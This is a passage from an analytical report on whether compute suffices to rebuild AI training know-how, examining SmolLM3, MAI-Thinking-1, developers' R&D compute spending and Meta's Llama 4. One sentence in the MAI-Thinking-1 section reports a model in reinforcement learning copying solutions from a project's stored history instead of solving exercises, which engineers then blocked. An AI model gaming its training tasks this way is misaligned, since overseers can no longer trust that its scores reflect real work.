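The baseline and the changed models in the 3-billion-parameter ablations all had the seed bug, so running more of these ablations would not have exposed it. The team noticed the problem only because it could compare SmolLM3 with a model it had trained without the split.

Once someone suspected the splitting of layers, testing it required little compute. For instance, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice on 100 billion tokens would take about 2,600 GPU-hours at the speed Hugging Face planned for, less than 1% of the final run. A rich newcomer could afford to test every part of its software this way without suspecting any particular one. But someone would still have to include the splitting of layers among the parts to test, which an experienced team had failed to do. The newcomer would also have no old checkpoints of its own, though Hugging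 Face advises developers to ask the makers of open models for theirs.

The dataloader fault is even stronger evidence against the view that compute is enough. The decisive tests ran on a single machine, and a larger cluster would only have made the idle time more expensive. A rehearsal with the real number of training steps would have helped, and it takes almost no compute if someone thinks to run it.

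During post-training, the team found a bug that its benchmarks could not detect. The scores looked fine, but when team members asked the model to act like a pirate, it ignored them. The bug had deleted the system message, the standing instructions that set a persona, from every training example. Fixing the bug did not change the scores. Testing a model by talking to it takes a good habit more than rare talent, and a newcomer can now learn the habit by reading about it.

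In other cases the team relied on judgement instead of more compute. In tests on 100 billion tokens, a learning rate of 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002. The team still chose the lower rate because it worried that the higher one would become unstable over a much longer run. To settle the question by experiment, it would have had to train on the full 11 trillion tokens a second time, using another 276,480 GPU-hours. A company with ten times the chips could do that instead of relying on its engineers' instinct.

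Work after the release required both a diagnosis and a sweep of training runs. SmolLM3 has one mode that reasons at length and another that answers directly. The team applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to the direct mode, using mathematics problems. Scores rose, but the answers also got longer. When the researchers read them, they saw that the direct mode had become a copy of the reasoning mode. They added a penalty for long answers and tried a range of limits. At 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, the model kept most of the gain without the extra length. Training both modes together has remained unstable, and Hugging Face has not published a solution.

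### Small teams, frequent training and borrowed baselines

The Smol Training Playbook says that to pre-train a model like Llama 3 today, "you probably only need two or three people", provided they have enough compute. This would support the claim that anyone with enough compute can rebuild the know-how, but it is an estimate by experienced researchers, who did not test it on beginners. The SmolLM3 release post lists 23 authors, although their work also included post-training and evaluation. Llama 3 also came in sizes far larger than SmolLM3, and large clusters, the largest of which now have more than 100,000 chips, bring faults of their own. In one test on 16 machines, a single overheating chip cut communication speed across the whole group from 350 to 100 gigabytes per second.

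Another of Hugging Face's statements supports the skill-barrier view: "the more often you train, the better your team will become". The company expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year, and gives Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek as examples. Its own history fits this view, beginning with BLOOM, an open counterpart to GPT-3 that dozens of contributors spent a year building. On the last day of a later run, for the code model StarCoder, a leftover command deleted the whole folder of checkpoints, and the team now recommends automatic backups. After SmolLM2 had difficulties with long texts, the team designed SmolLM3 to handle them from the start.

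This evidence doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of compute. Teams that train models often also use more chips, and nobody has compared two teams with equal compute and different amounts of practice. If *The Smol Training Playbook* is right, a team with enough chips can gain the skill, but only at a limited pace. The playbook recommends building a new model every two or three months, which would give a newcomer four to six rounds of learning in its first year, however much money it has.

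SmolLM3 needed so little compute because it built on earlier models, as nearly every successful model does. Qwen's first models started from Llama's architecture, and Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's. According to Hugging Face, a proven design carries the results of thousands of experiments by many organisations over several years, and "starting fresh means rediscovering every problem yourself". SmolLM3 took its general design from Llama and the layout of its test model from Qwen2.5-3B. Much of its post-training data consisted of answers written by larger models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The 161,280 GPU-hours therefore went into adapting existing know-how. Recreating that know-how would have taken far more compute, but the published figures don't show how much more.

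Others can now build on SmolLM3's published recipe. *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how Siri, a researcher at the company Pluralis, repeated the main stages of SmolLM3's post-training on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B within weeks, using a single machine with eight older chips. The model's score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from about 2% to 72%, but its score on graduate-level science questions rose only from about 23% to 28% at best. In one stage the machine ran short of memory, so Siri had to cut the maximum length of the training examples from about 24,000 tokens to 8,000 and drop the longer ones. The science score then fell to 21% in the reasoning mode. Because the recipe and most of the data came from Hugging Face, this shows that a competent person can apply published know-how with modest hardware, though a shortage of compute can still spoil a step.

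A developer saves the most compute when it can learn from a stronger model. Hugging Face reproduces figures from the Qwen team for two ways of improving a small model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and brought the model to 67.6% on a mathematics competition test. A form of distillation, in which the small model wrote answers and a larger one graded them, took 1,800 GPU-hours and brought it to 74.4%. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Hugging Face says this is why DeepSeek went straight to reinforcement learning when it built R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1.

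## Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and the routine of testing at several scales

Hugging Face built SmolLM3 on a modest budget and trained it partly on the answers of stronger models. Microsoft's AI division had far more chips and chose to train its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, without such distillation from other companies' models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report of more than 100 pages published in June 2026, describes a routine for using compute to learn how to train models. This is close to what a rich company can do according to the reduction claim. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* explains the ban on distillation by arguing that a model that imitates another stays tied to its teacher's design choices.

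The model is a mixture of experts with about 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. By the rule of thumb, pre-training on 30 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 30 times SmolLM3's final run. The model was good but not the best of its time. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, it scored 52.8%, against 53.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 58.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, it scored 46%, against 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human raters preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons and preferred Sonnet's in 45%.

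### The ladder

Microsoft tests each change at several sizes before adopting it. Its scaling ladder has eight rungs. The last column below applies the rule of thumb to a model trained on 100 tokens per active parameter.

| Layers | Active parameters | Total parameters | FLOP at 100 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 365 million | 3.9 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 18 | 760 million | 13 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ |
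| 24 | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 1 × 10²¹ |
| 30 | 2.6 billion | 58 billion | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 36 | 4.0 billion | 100 billion | 1 × 10²² |
| 42 | 6.1 billion | 159 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| 66 | 21.7 billion | 615 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| 78 | 35.6 billion | 1,015 billion | 8 × 10²³ |

The number of layers determines everything else about a model's shape. Its width, for instance, is the number of layers times 256/3, which gives 1,024 for the smallest model and 6,656 for the largest. The released model is a slightly adjusted version of the largest one.

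Every model in a comparison is trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 for architecture tests. A model with twice as many active parameters is therefore trained on twice as many tokens and uses four times the compute. The team trains a candidate design at several model sizes and compares it with the current baseline. If the candidate's advantage persists across those sizes, the change becomes part of the baseline for the next test. Other large developers, including Meta, work in a similar way.

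Training the four smallest models once, at 100 tokens per parameter, takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Microsoft could run a thousand such tests with the compute it used for its final pre-training. But the final run trained a much larger model on far more text, about 865 tokens per active parameter.

### Calculating an efficiency gain

To compare a candidate with the baseline, the team first fits a curve to the baseline's results:

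L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the team used, A sets how much loss there is to remove, and α sets how quickly compute removes it. Suppose a candidate reaches a loss of L′ with compute C′. Putting L′ into the baseline's equation and solving for C gives the compute that the baseline would need to do equally well:

L′ − E = A·C^(−α)

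C = [A / (L′ − E)]^(1/α)

The efficiency gain is this C divided by C′.

This example uses invented values of A = 1, E = 1 and α = 0.1, with compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP. With 100 units, the baseline reaches a loss of 100^(−0.1) + 1, or 1.631, and a candidate reaches 1.620. The baseline would need (1/0.62)¹⁰ ≈ 119 units to match the candidate, so the efficiency gain is 1.19. A difference in loss of less than 1% therefore corresponds to 19% more compute, which makes the estimated gain sensitive to small measurement errors. Measuring the candidate's loss 0.002 too high would lower the estimate from 1.19 to 1.15.

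Suppose the same candidate had reached 1.970 with 1 unit of compute, where the baseline reaches 2.000. Its gain there would be (1/0.97)¹⁰ ≈ 1.36. The gain would then have fallen from 1.36 to 1.19 as compute rose a hundredfold, and the team would have to consider whether any of it would remain at full size. With a scale-dependent improvement, the gain would grow with compute.

### Two tests of the expert layers

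In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. Developers commonly put these experts in every layer, but Microsoft alternates expert layers with ordinary ones. The team compared this layout with two versions that had experts in every layer, using models of 12 to 30 layers. Measured in FLOP, the better of the two was slightly more efficient than Microsoft's layout, with a gain of 1.03. When the team used training time instead of FLOP, the gain fell to 0.82. Microsoft stayed with its own layout, which would need only 82% of the time to reach the same loss because it kept the chips busier.

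Both measures have limits. Microsoft AI normally counts FLOP because timing favours established designs, which engineers have had longer to speed up. A company with different chips, or faster software for running its model's experts, might reasonably choose the other layout. The result depends partly on Microsoft's hardware, so a newcomer who read it would still have to repeat the timing on their own.

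The other test compared totals of 256, 512 and 1,024 experts, with eight active per token in every case. Relative to 256 experts, 512 gave an efficiency gain of about 1.19 and 1,024 gave about 1.35. The gains held up as compute increased, although the largest test runs used only about a thousandth of the final run's compute. Microsoft chose 512 rather than 1,024 to balance the model's quality against the cost of training and running it.

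### Choosing the data

Microsoft had hundreds of data sources and could not try every combination. It trained several thousand small models, with between 760 million and 4 billion active parameters, on different mixtures and looked at which sources were associated with better results. To refine its best mixture, it sorted the data into about ten categories. It then alternated between adjusting the proportions within one category, while holding the rest constant, and adjusting the balance between categories. It retrained the most promising candidates with about 2.8 times the compute and found that the same mixture still performed best.

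The team added the extra check after a result from small models reversed at a larger scale. For an earlier generation of models, it had compared a mixture containing about 50% code with one that favoured science and engineering. Small models did better on science questions when trained on the science-heavy mixture. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led at first, but the code-heavy one overtook it midway, even on the science test. The researchers traced the reversal to two sources of good but repetitive scientific text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one. They suspect that a larger model soon learns all it can from such text.

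By the rule of thumb, those two runs took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 90% of the compute used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1. This is some of the best evidence for the reduction claim, because results from the small models were misleading and only very large runs revealed the mistake. Anyone who reads the technical report now knows to look for repetitive sources.

Code makes up 55% of the final mixture, compared with 10% for SmolLM3. The gap is in large part because Microsoft had decided in advance to value code more, though the two models also differ in size and in how their makers tested them.

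### The hand-set target

Microsoft ranks mixtures and designs by a single number, which combines nearly 40 tests in five categories:

Target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

The team set these weights by hand. A change that improves the coding score by 1% and worsens the multilingual score by 5% counts as progress, since 0.5 × 1 is more than 0.05 × 5. With equal weights, the same change would fail. With more compute, a company can find a better mixture for a given target, but it still has to decide what its model should be good at.

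Writing the tests also takes judgement. Most public benchmarks score a model's answers, and Microsoft found that trivial formatting details could distort the scores of unfinished models. One mathematics test requires a particular way of marking the final answer, and one programming test mixes two conventions for ending a line. The team instead measures how well a model predicts the text of good solutions, which takes less compute and is less sensitive to format. It also keeps its tests private because public ones leak into training data. Leakage had produced odd results, such as data meant to improve coding that also raised scores on obscure trivia. A rich newcomer could commission some of these tests from outside vendors, as Microsoft did, but others came from Microsoft's private code and from conversations with its earlier models, which a newcomer would not have.

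Predicting text well is only a stand-in for being useful after post-training. Microsoft AI says that finding the early measurements that best predict later performance is an open challenge. For example, developers usually lower the learning rate to about a hundredth of its peak by the end of pre-training. Microsoft stopped at a tenth because this gave better results after reinforcement learning, a benefit it could not have found by scoring a ladder only on pre-training loss.

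Microsoft's base model predicted four kinds of unseen text better than Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 did, but worse than the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. These private tests probably favour Microsoft's model, because Microsoft had also used them to guide its design choices.

### Learning to reason without a teacher

The base model had seen no worked examples of machine reasoning when reinforcement learning began. For each problem, it first wrote 16 answers. If between 5% and 80% were right, it wrote a full set of 128, because the problem was neither too hard nor too easy. The training program then scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 32 of the 128 answers are right and each earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.7 and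 a wrong one about −0.6. The program then made the choices in high-scoring answers more likely. The rewards also included small adjustments for length and for drifting out of English.

Microsoft changed this published method in two ways. It added a control to keep the model's word choices from becoming too uniform or too random during a long run. The control loosens the limits on each update when variety falls below a target and tightens them when variety rises above it. Microsoft also put a hard cap on extreme updates, because they had sometimes ruined a run.

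Early runs collapsed anyway. One program generated the answers and another did the training, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same text. The differences built up over long answers until training failed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the parameters had been damaged well before the scores dropped. The team collected about a million of the model's own successful solutions, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them and continued from there. Collapses became rarer as engineers brought the two programs' probabilities closer together. As with SmolLM3's seed bug, more chips would have produced more collapsed runs until someone worked out the cause.

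Preparing the practice material also took a lot of work. The team started with 102 million proposed code changes from the public site GitHub and ended with about 266,000 programming exercises that a computer could set up and mark. The model sometimes found the real solution in a project's stored history instead of working one out, so the engineers deleted all history after each exercise's starting point.

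### Keeping 8,192 chips at work

Pre-training ran on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Microsoft puts the run's "goodput", the time an ideal run would have taken divided by the time the real one took, at 90%. The run lost 51 hours, which implies a total of about three weeks. Of the lost hours, 18 went to slow running, 14 to complete stops, and 6.5 to repeating work after a failure. The training loss spiked several times early on and recovered by itself, and nobody changed the settings during the run.

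Microsoft's run went more smoothly than SmolLM3's, in large part because the team had practiced. This was the fifth major version of the design, and the team had already trained on 4,096 and then 8,192 chips of the same kind. Engineers ran long stress tests on machines before adding them to the cluster, and they excluded several racks with too few healthy machines. They also gave up some speed so that two runs with the same hardware, software and settings would produce exactly the same model.

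The move from the second version of the design to the fourth shows the value of the engineering. The fourth had an efficiency gain of 1.69 in FLOP, but at first the chips ran at only 16% of their theoretical speed, down from 22%. That would have reduced the real gain per chip-hour to 1.69 × 16/22, or about 1.23. New software raised the speed to 20% of the theoretical maximum and the real gain to about 1.54. More than half of the benefit therefore depended on people who could write fast code for unfamiliar chips. Microsoft already ran one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it was not a typical newcomer in this respect.

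### Where the ideas came from

A ladder can only rank the candidates people choose to test. One successful candidate was an unusually high rate of dropout, the random switching off of some of a network's numbers during training. Another came from looking inside an untrained network, where the attention layers were blurring tokens together and sending too many of them to the same experts. The researchers switched off those layers at the start of training, and tests confirmed that this helped. The ratio of width to depth was the same on every rung, so the ladder could not show whether another ratio would be better.

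Many of the other ideas came from outside:

| Part of the system | Outside source |
|---|---|
| Mix of short-range and long-range attention | Google's Gemma 3 |
| Splitting text into tokens | OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer |
| Compressing tokens on their way to the experts | Nvidia's LatentMoE |
| Spreading work evenly among experts | Alibaba's Qwen team |
| Basic reinforcement-learning method | DeepSeek's GRPO |
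| Moving tokens between chips | DeepSeek's DeepEP |
| Generating answers during reinforcement learning | SGLang, an open-source program |
| Finding near-duplicates and grading web pages about code | Alibaba's Qwen3 models |

The last row qualifies the ban on distillation. Microsoft did not pre-train on text generated by Qwen models, but it used them to help decide which text to keep. It also used language models not named in the technical report to rewrite exercises and create practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

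Microsoft also had private access to OpenAI's methods. The agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced that October gives it rights to OpenAI's "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" until 2030, or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, if that comes sooner. It also has rights to the architecture and parameters of OpenAI's models. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, was already studying OpenAI's secret algorithms in 2024, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024). But legal access did not guarantee that Microsoft understood the methods. Holmes, a reporter at The Information, describes a video call on which Suleyman, annoyed that OpenAI's staff had not supplied documentation, pressed them to explain how o1 reasoned. It is unclear how much of OpenAI's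 know-how reached the team behind MAI-Thinking-1.

The team was also experienced. Its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, came with Suleyman from the start-up Inflection in March 2024, according to Goldman and Kahn's (2025) *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. They add that Microsoft had also recruited researchers from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2025) names Matthias Minderer, a former DeepMind scientist, and two colleagues, Tagliasacchi and Borsos, among the earlier recruits. Windows Central, citing the Financial Times, later reported that Microsoft had hired about 24 people from DeepMind. Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Ai2's open OLMo models, has also joined, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, though perhaps too late to affect this model.

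The order of events does not show which factor mattered most. Until the 2025 agreement, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI capped the compute Microsoft could use to train its own model. Microsoft was hiring veterans throughout the period before the cap was lifted, and it released MAI-Thinking-1 about eight months afterwards. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that self-sufficiency required heavy spending on chips but depended most on the team's culture.

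### The missing total

Microsoft's technical report doesn't give the total compute used for experiments. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* omits even the training time, and Suleyman declined to tell Fortune how many chips the team had. If the data search alone involved 3,000 models, each trained on 100 tokens per parameter, it took between about 0.17 and 4.6 times as much compute as the final pre-training, depending on whether the models were all of the smallest size or all of the largest.

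The published details do allow a rough minimum estimate of the compute Microsoft used for experiments. The two runs that exposed the bad mixture used nearly 90% as much compute as the final pre-training. Microsoft also trained another 23-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, and if that was a separate run, the three together used about 1.5 times as much compute as the final pre-training. For SmolLM3, all the tests and repairs came to 58% of the final run. Microsoft's experiments almost certainly used more compute than its final pre-training, but the case doesn't show how much is needed to develop the know-how. As with SmolLM3, even a complete total would leave out the compute used to develop the borrowed designs.

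## How OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai divided their research compute

Microsoft has not published what it spent on experiments, and few large developers do. Press reports and stock market disclosures provide enough information for an estimate for three companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), spent on research and development (R&D) compute with the probable cost of their final training runs. The last two columns below show the estimated shares as amounts of money.

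| Company | Period | R&D compute | Final-run share | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

For every dollar that OpenAI spent on final runs, it spent about nine on other R&D compute. Z.ai spent about seven and MiniMax a little over three. For SmolLM3, each GPU-hour of final training was accompanied by 0.58 GPU-hours of other R&D compute.

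### The spending totals

OpenAI's total comes from figures that the company showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later reported. The figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024, and added the $3 billion to get $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years instead, the total would be $6 billion and the final-run share about 8%. The figures also included a projection for the last quarter of the year.

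The Chinese totals are more reliable, because MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish accounts before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but both may be too low. Z.ai's covers only what it paid outside providers for compute and leaves out the hardware it owns, so its final-run share is probably lower than 12.3%. For MiniMax, Epoch AI elsewhere gives almost the same amount, $142 million, for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If that is right, a full year cost more than $141 million and MiniMax's share was below 22.6%.

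### The cost of the final runs

None of the three companies says what its final runs cost. For most models, Denain and Wu started from an estimate of the training FLOP and converted it to dollars:

Cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can theoretically do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. Nvidia's H800, the chip they assumed, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation it does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.12 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

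Nobody outside the companies knows the real utilisation or price. Denain and Wu assumed that utilisation in pre-training was likely 15 to 35% and the price likely $1.50 to $3.00. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less fully because the model spends much of the time generating answers. The article gives inconsistent figures for utilisation at this stage, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The appendix's range would make the stage about three times as expensive.

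They combined these uncertainties by running the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. Each run used one price and one set of utilisation rates for all of the models, so a wrong guess about rental prices moves every model's cost in the same direction instead of averaging out.

Companies pay for training some months before they release the model, so the estimates match each period of spending with models released one quarter later. The choice of lag matters most for Z.ai, whose spending was growing very fast. It spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which leaves about $33 million for the six months before that. If Z.ai takes longer than a quarter to release a model, part of the increase paid for models outside the comparison, and the 12.3% estimate is too low.

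### How wrong the shares could be

OpenAI's share depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, inferred partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price per hour. Mid-range values give about $390 million, most of the $480 million. The highest values give $1.2 billion, or 24% of OpenAI's R&D compute.

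The share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final training runs depends on the cost of its video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put that model's final run at between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Even at $51 million, with everything else at its middle estimate, final runs would take about 48% of MiniMax's R&D compute. Several estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction to overturn the finding that final runs were a minority of the spending.

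The ranking of the companies is much less certain. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%, which contains the central estimates for all three companies. But this calculation understates the share because it removes Hailuo's final runs and leaves the experiments behind them in the total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the R&D compute, the share for the company's other models would be about 18%.

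### What the rest of the money bought

Companies use much of this experiment compute for work other than ordinary experiments. Some of it goes to generating synthetic training data for the next model, which has to be done again when the recipe changes. Some goes to training models that are never released. A full-size run counts as a final run only if the company decides to sell the result, so a disappointing one counts as experiment compute.

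Some of the money is wasted because chips sit idle between tests, jobs fail, and engineers hold machines while they look for bugs. Final runs keep the chips busier, so they account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. For example, if final runs take 10% of the money and use the chips twice as efficiently as the other work, they do about 18% of the FLOP.

The remainder is therefore a poor estimate of what training know-how costs. It includes a good deal of spending on things other than know-how, as well as research for models that came out later or never will. It also excludes staff, who cost MiniMax $48 million in the first nine months of 2025, about a third of its R&D compute bill, and Z.ai $72 million in half a year, about two fifths of its bill. Those sums cover all employees, so the researchers cost less, but the reduction claim assumes staff are easy to obtain, and at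 these two companies they were a large expense.

A low final-run share also doesn't show whether a company is good at research, because a company will have a low share if it tests its ideas carefully or if its jobs keep crashing. All three percentages are consistent with both sides of the dispute.

### Finding a result and using it

The percentages help separate the cost of finding a result from the cost of using it once it is known. If a company divided $100 million of R&D compute roughly as OpenAI did, it would spend $90 million on the search for results and $10 million on the final run. A rival that already knew all those results could train the same model for $10 million. Or it could spend the full $100 million on one run with ten times the compute, enough to train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text.

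By this reasoning, a rival with perfect knowledge would have spent about a tenth as much as OpenAI, an eighth as much as Z.ai and a quarter as much as MiniMax. These savings are upper limits, because the rival would still have to produce its own data, get its own cluster working and pay for idle chips.

The saving also depends on the kind of know-how. Microsoft needed two huge runs to learn about repetitive scientific text, but another developer can use the finding after reading one sentence. Hugging Face's seed bug is just as easy to describe, but the description helps only people whose software has the same fault. Judgement about what to test next hardly transfers this way, because a rival can use every finding without learning how to choose the next experiment.

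The reduction claim depends on how much it costs to find the know-how, and OpenAI's $4.5 billion is a bad estimate of that. It includes idle chips and work on later products, which a newcomer would not need to pay for. But it also leaves out earlier spending, because it covers a single year and OpenAI began that year with what it had learned from GPT-4 and earlier models.

### The catch-up prediction

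If results take much more compute to find than to use, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what the leaders found. Denain and Wu therefore expect followers to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs than leaders do.

MiniMax fits, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. It also had help from distillation, if Anthropic is right that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's, a difference well within the margin of error, even though it was also a follower and had about a twenty-third of OpenAI's R&D compute.

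The prediction relies on a weak assumption that a follower will use less compute for experiments when it needs fewer of them to catch up. It might run just as many and look for something new. Z.ai could have copied a great deal and then used the compute it saved to test its own ideas, in which case its low share is weak evidence of how easily results spread. It could also have had to retest published results extensively on its own data and chips. The totals do not separate these two kinds of experiment, which have opposite implications for how much compute it takes to use known results.

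Three companies are too few to establish a difference between leaders and followers, especially when the only leader, OpenAI, was observed for a single year and the two followers differ from each other. But the pattern at OpenAI is not unique to one rich American company, since it also appears at firms with a small fraction of its budget. Even MiniMax, the best case for catch-up, did not rely solely on other people's findings.

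### What Anthropic's accounts add

Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would go public and reveal their spending. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that October. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that compute went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

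This split separates research compute from compute used to serve customers, but it doesn't show how much of the research compute went to final runs. Company accounts are little help, because spending labeled "training" can include more than final runs. Press reports said that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on "training" in 2025, and Epoch AI treats the whole amount as R&D compute. OpenAI's $3 billion for training in 2024 was about six times the estimated cost of its final runs. Anthropic can't be added to the table as a fourth row because it doesn't publish the training FLOP of the Claude models.

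The accounts show how a leading company can now pay for its research out of revenue. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. MiniMax's R&D compute alone cost 2.7 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's cost nearly seven times its revenue in the first half of that year, so both relied on investors to fund their experiments. Anthropic also operates at a much larger scale, spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it spends as much in about a day and a half as MiniMax spends on R&D compute in a year.

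## Meta and xAI, two companies with ample compute

Meta pays for its AI research with profits from Facebook and Instagram, while xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, raised money from investors. Both had very large clusters before their models earned much, so they are better tests than most companies of whether compute is enough to rebuild unpublished know-how. But Meta already had years of experience when its model Llama 4 disappointed, and xAI began with well-known researchers, so neither company tests the effect of compute alone.

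### Llama 4 and 100,000 chips

Meta had experience and ample compute when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), the largest version of Llama 3.1, from July 2024, was the first open-weight model to compete with GPT-4. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that Llama 4 was training on more than 100,000 H100 chips, and TBPN Digest's *Meta's Llama 4 launch sparks open-source debate* (2025) gives the same round number at the time of release.

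Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*). Its final run took about 2.4 million GPU-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips supplies in a day. Meta had enough compute to train Maverick many times over.

LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, ranked a version of Maverick as the best open model, according to Huang and Palazzolo in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut*. People could not download that version. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to win votes. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests. In other tests, the released model ranked below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. A year later, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model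 since hiring Alexandr Wang* that critics had widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud.

A third model, Behemoth, is better evidence because it needed far more compute. It had 288 billion active parameters, and Meta used it to help train the smaller two. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft did with MAI-Thinking-1, the run took about eight times the compute of Microsoft's pre-training. Meta planned to release Behemoth in April, then postponed it to June, and then to the autumn or later. Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*, citing the Wall Street Journal. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that Meta was considering significant management changes in the group responsible for the model.

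Llama 4 is therefore a problem for the strong form of the reduction claim, because Meta had the chips and its staff had recently built a leading open model. A defender of the claim could argue that Meta used its compute for one enormous run instead of for experiments. If so, Meta misjudged how to use its chips, and buying more would not have corrected that mistake.

### New people and more chips

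In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival companies. Some of the pay packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

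Meta bought chips at the same time. Its capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026). By December 2025 the new unit was using the equivalent of about 996,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 90% range is wide, from 606,000 to 1.64 million, because outsiders don't know how Meta divides its chips between the unit and the rest of the business.

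The pay packages show that Meta, which had plenty of chips, thought it lacked something else, but they don't show what. It may have wanted the recruits' knowledge of rivals' unpublished results. The rivals had used their own compute to get those results, so this explanation is compatible with the reduction claim. Meta may instead have wanted the recruits' judgement, which should stay useful for longer because results go out of date as models change.

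Success took a while. Meta delayed the unit's first model early in 2026 after it fell short of rivals in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. In March, Meta set up a separate engineering group, outside Wang's unit, to build what a memo called a "data engine" for its models. Kahn writes that many observers saw this as a hedge against Wang failing. On 7 April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the results of the hiring spree an open question. Meta released the delayed model, Muse Spark, the next day.

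### What the tenfold claim measures

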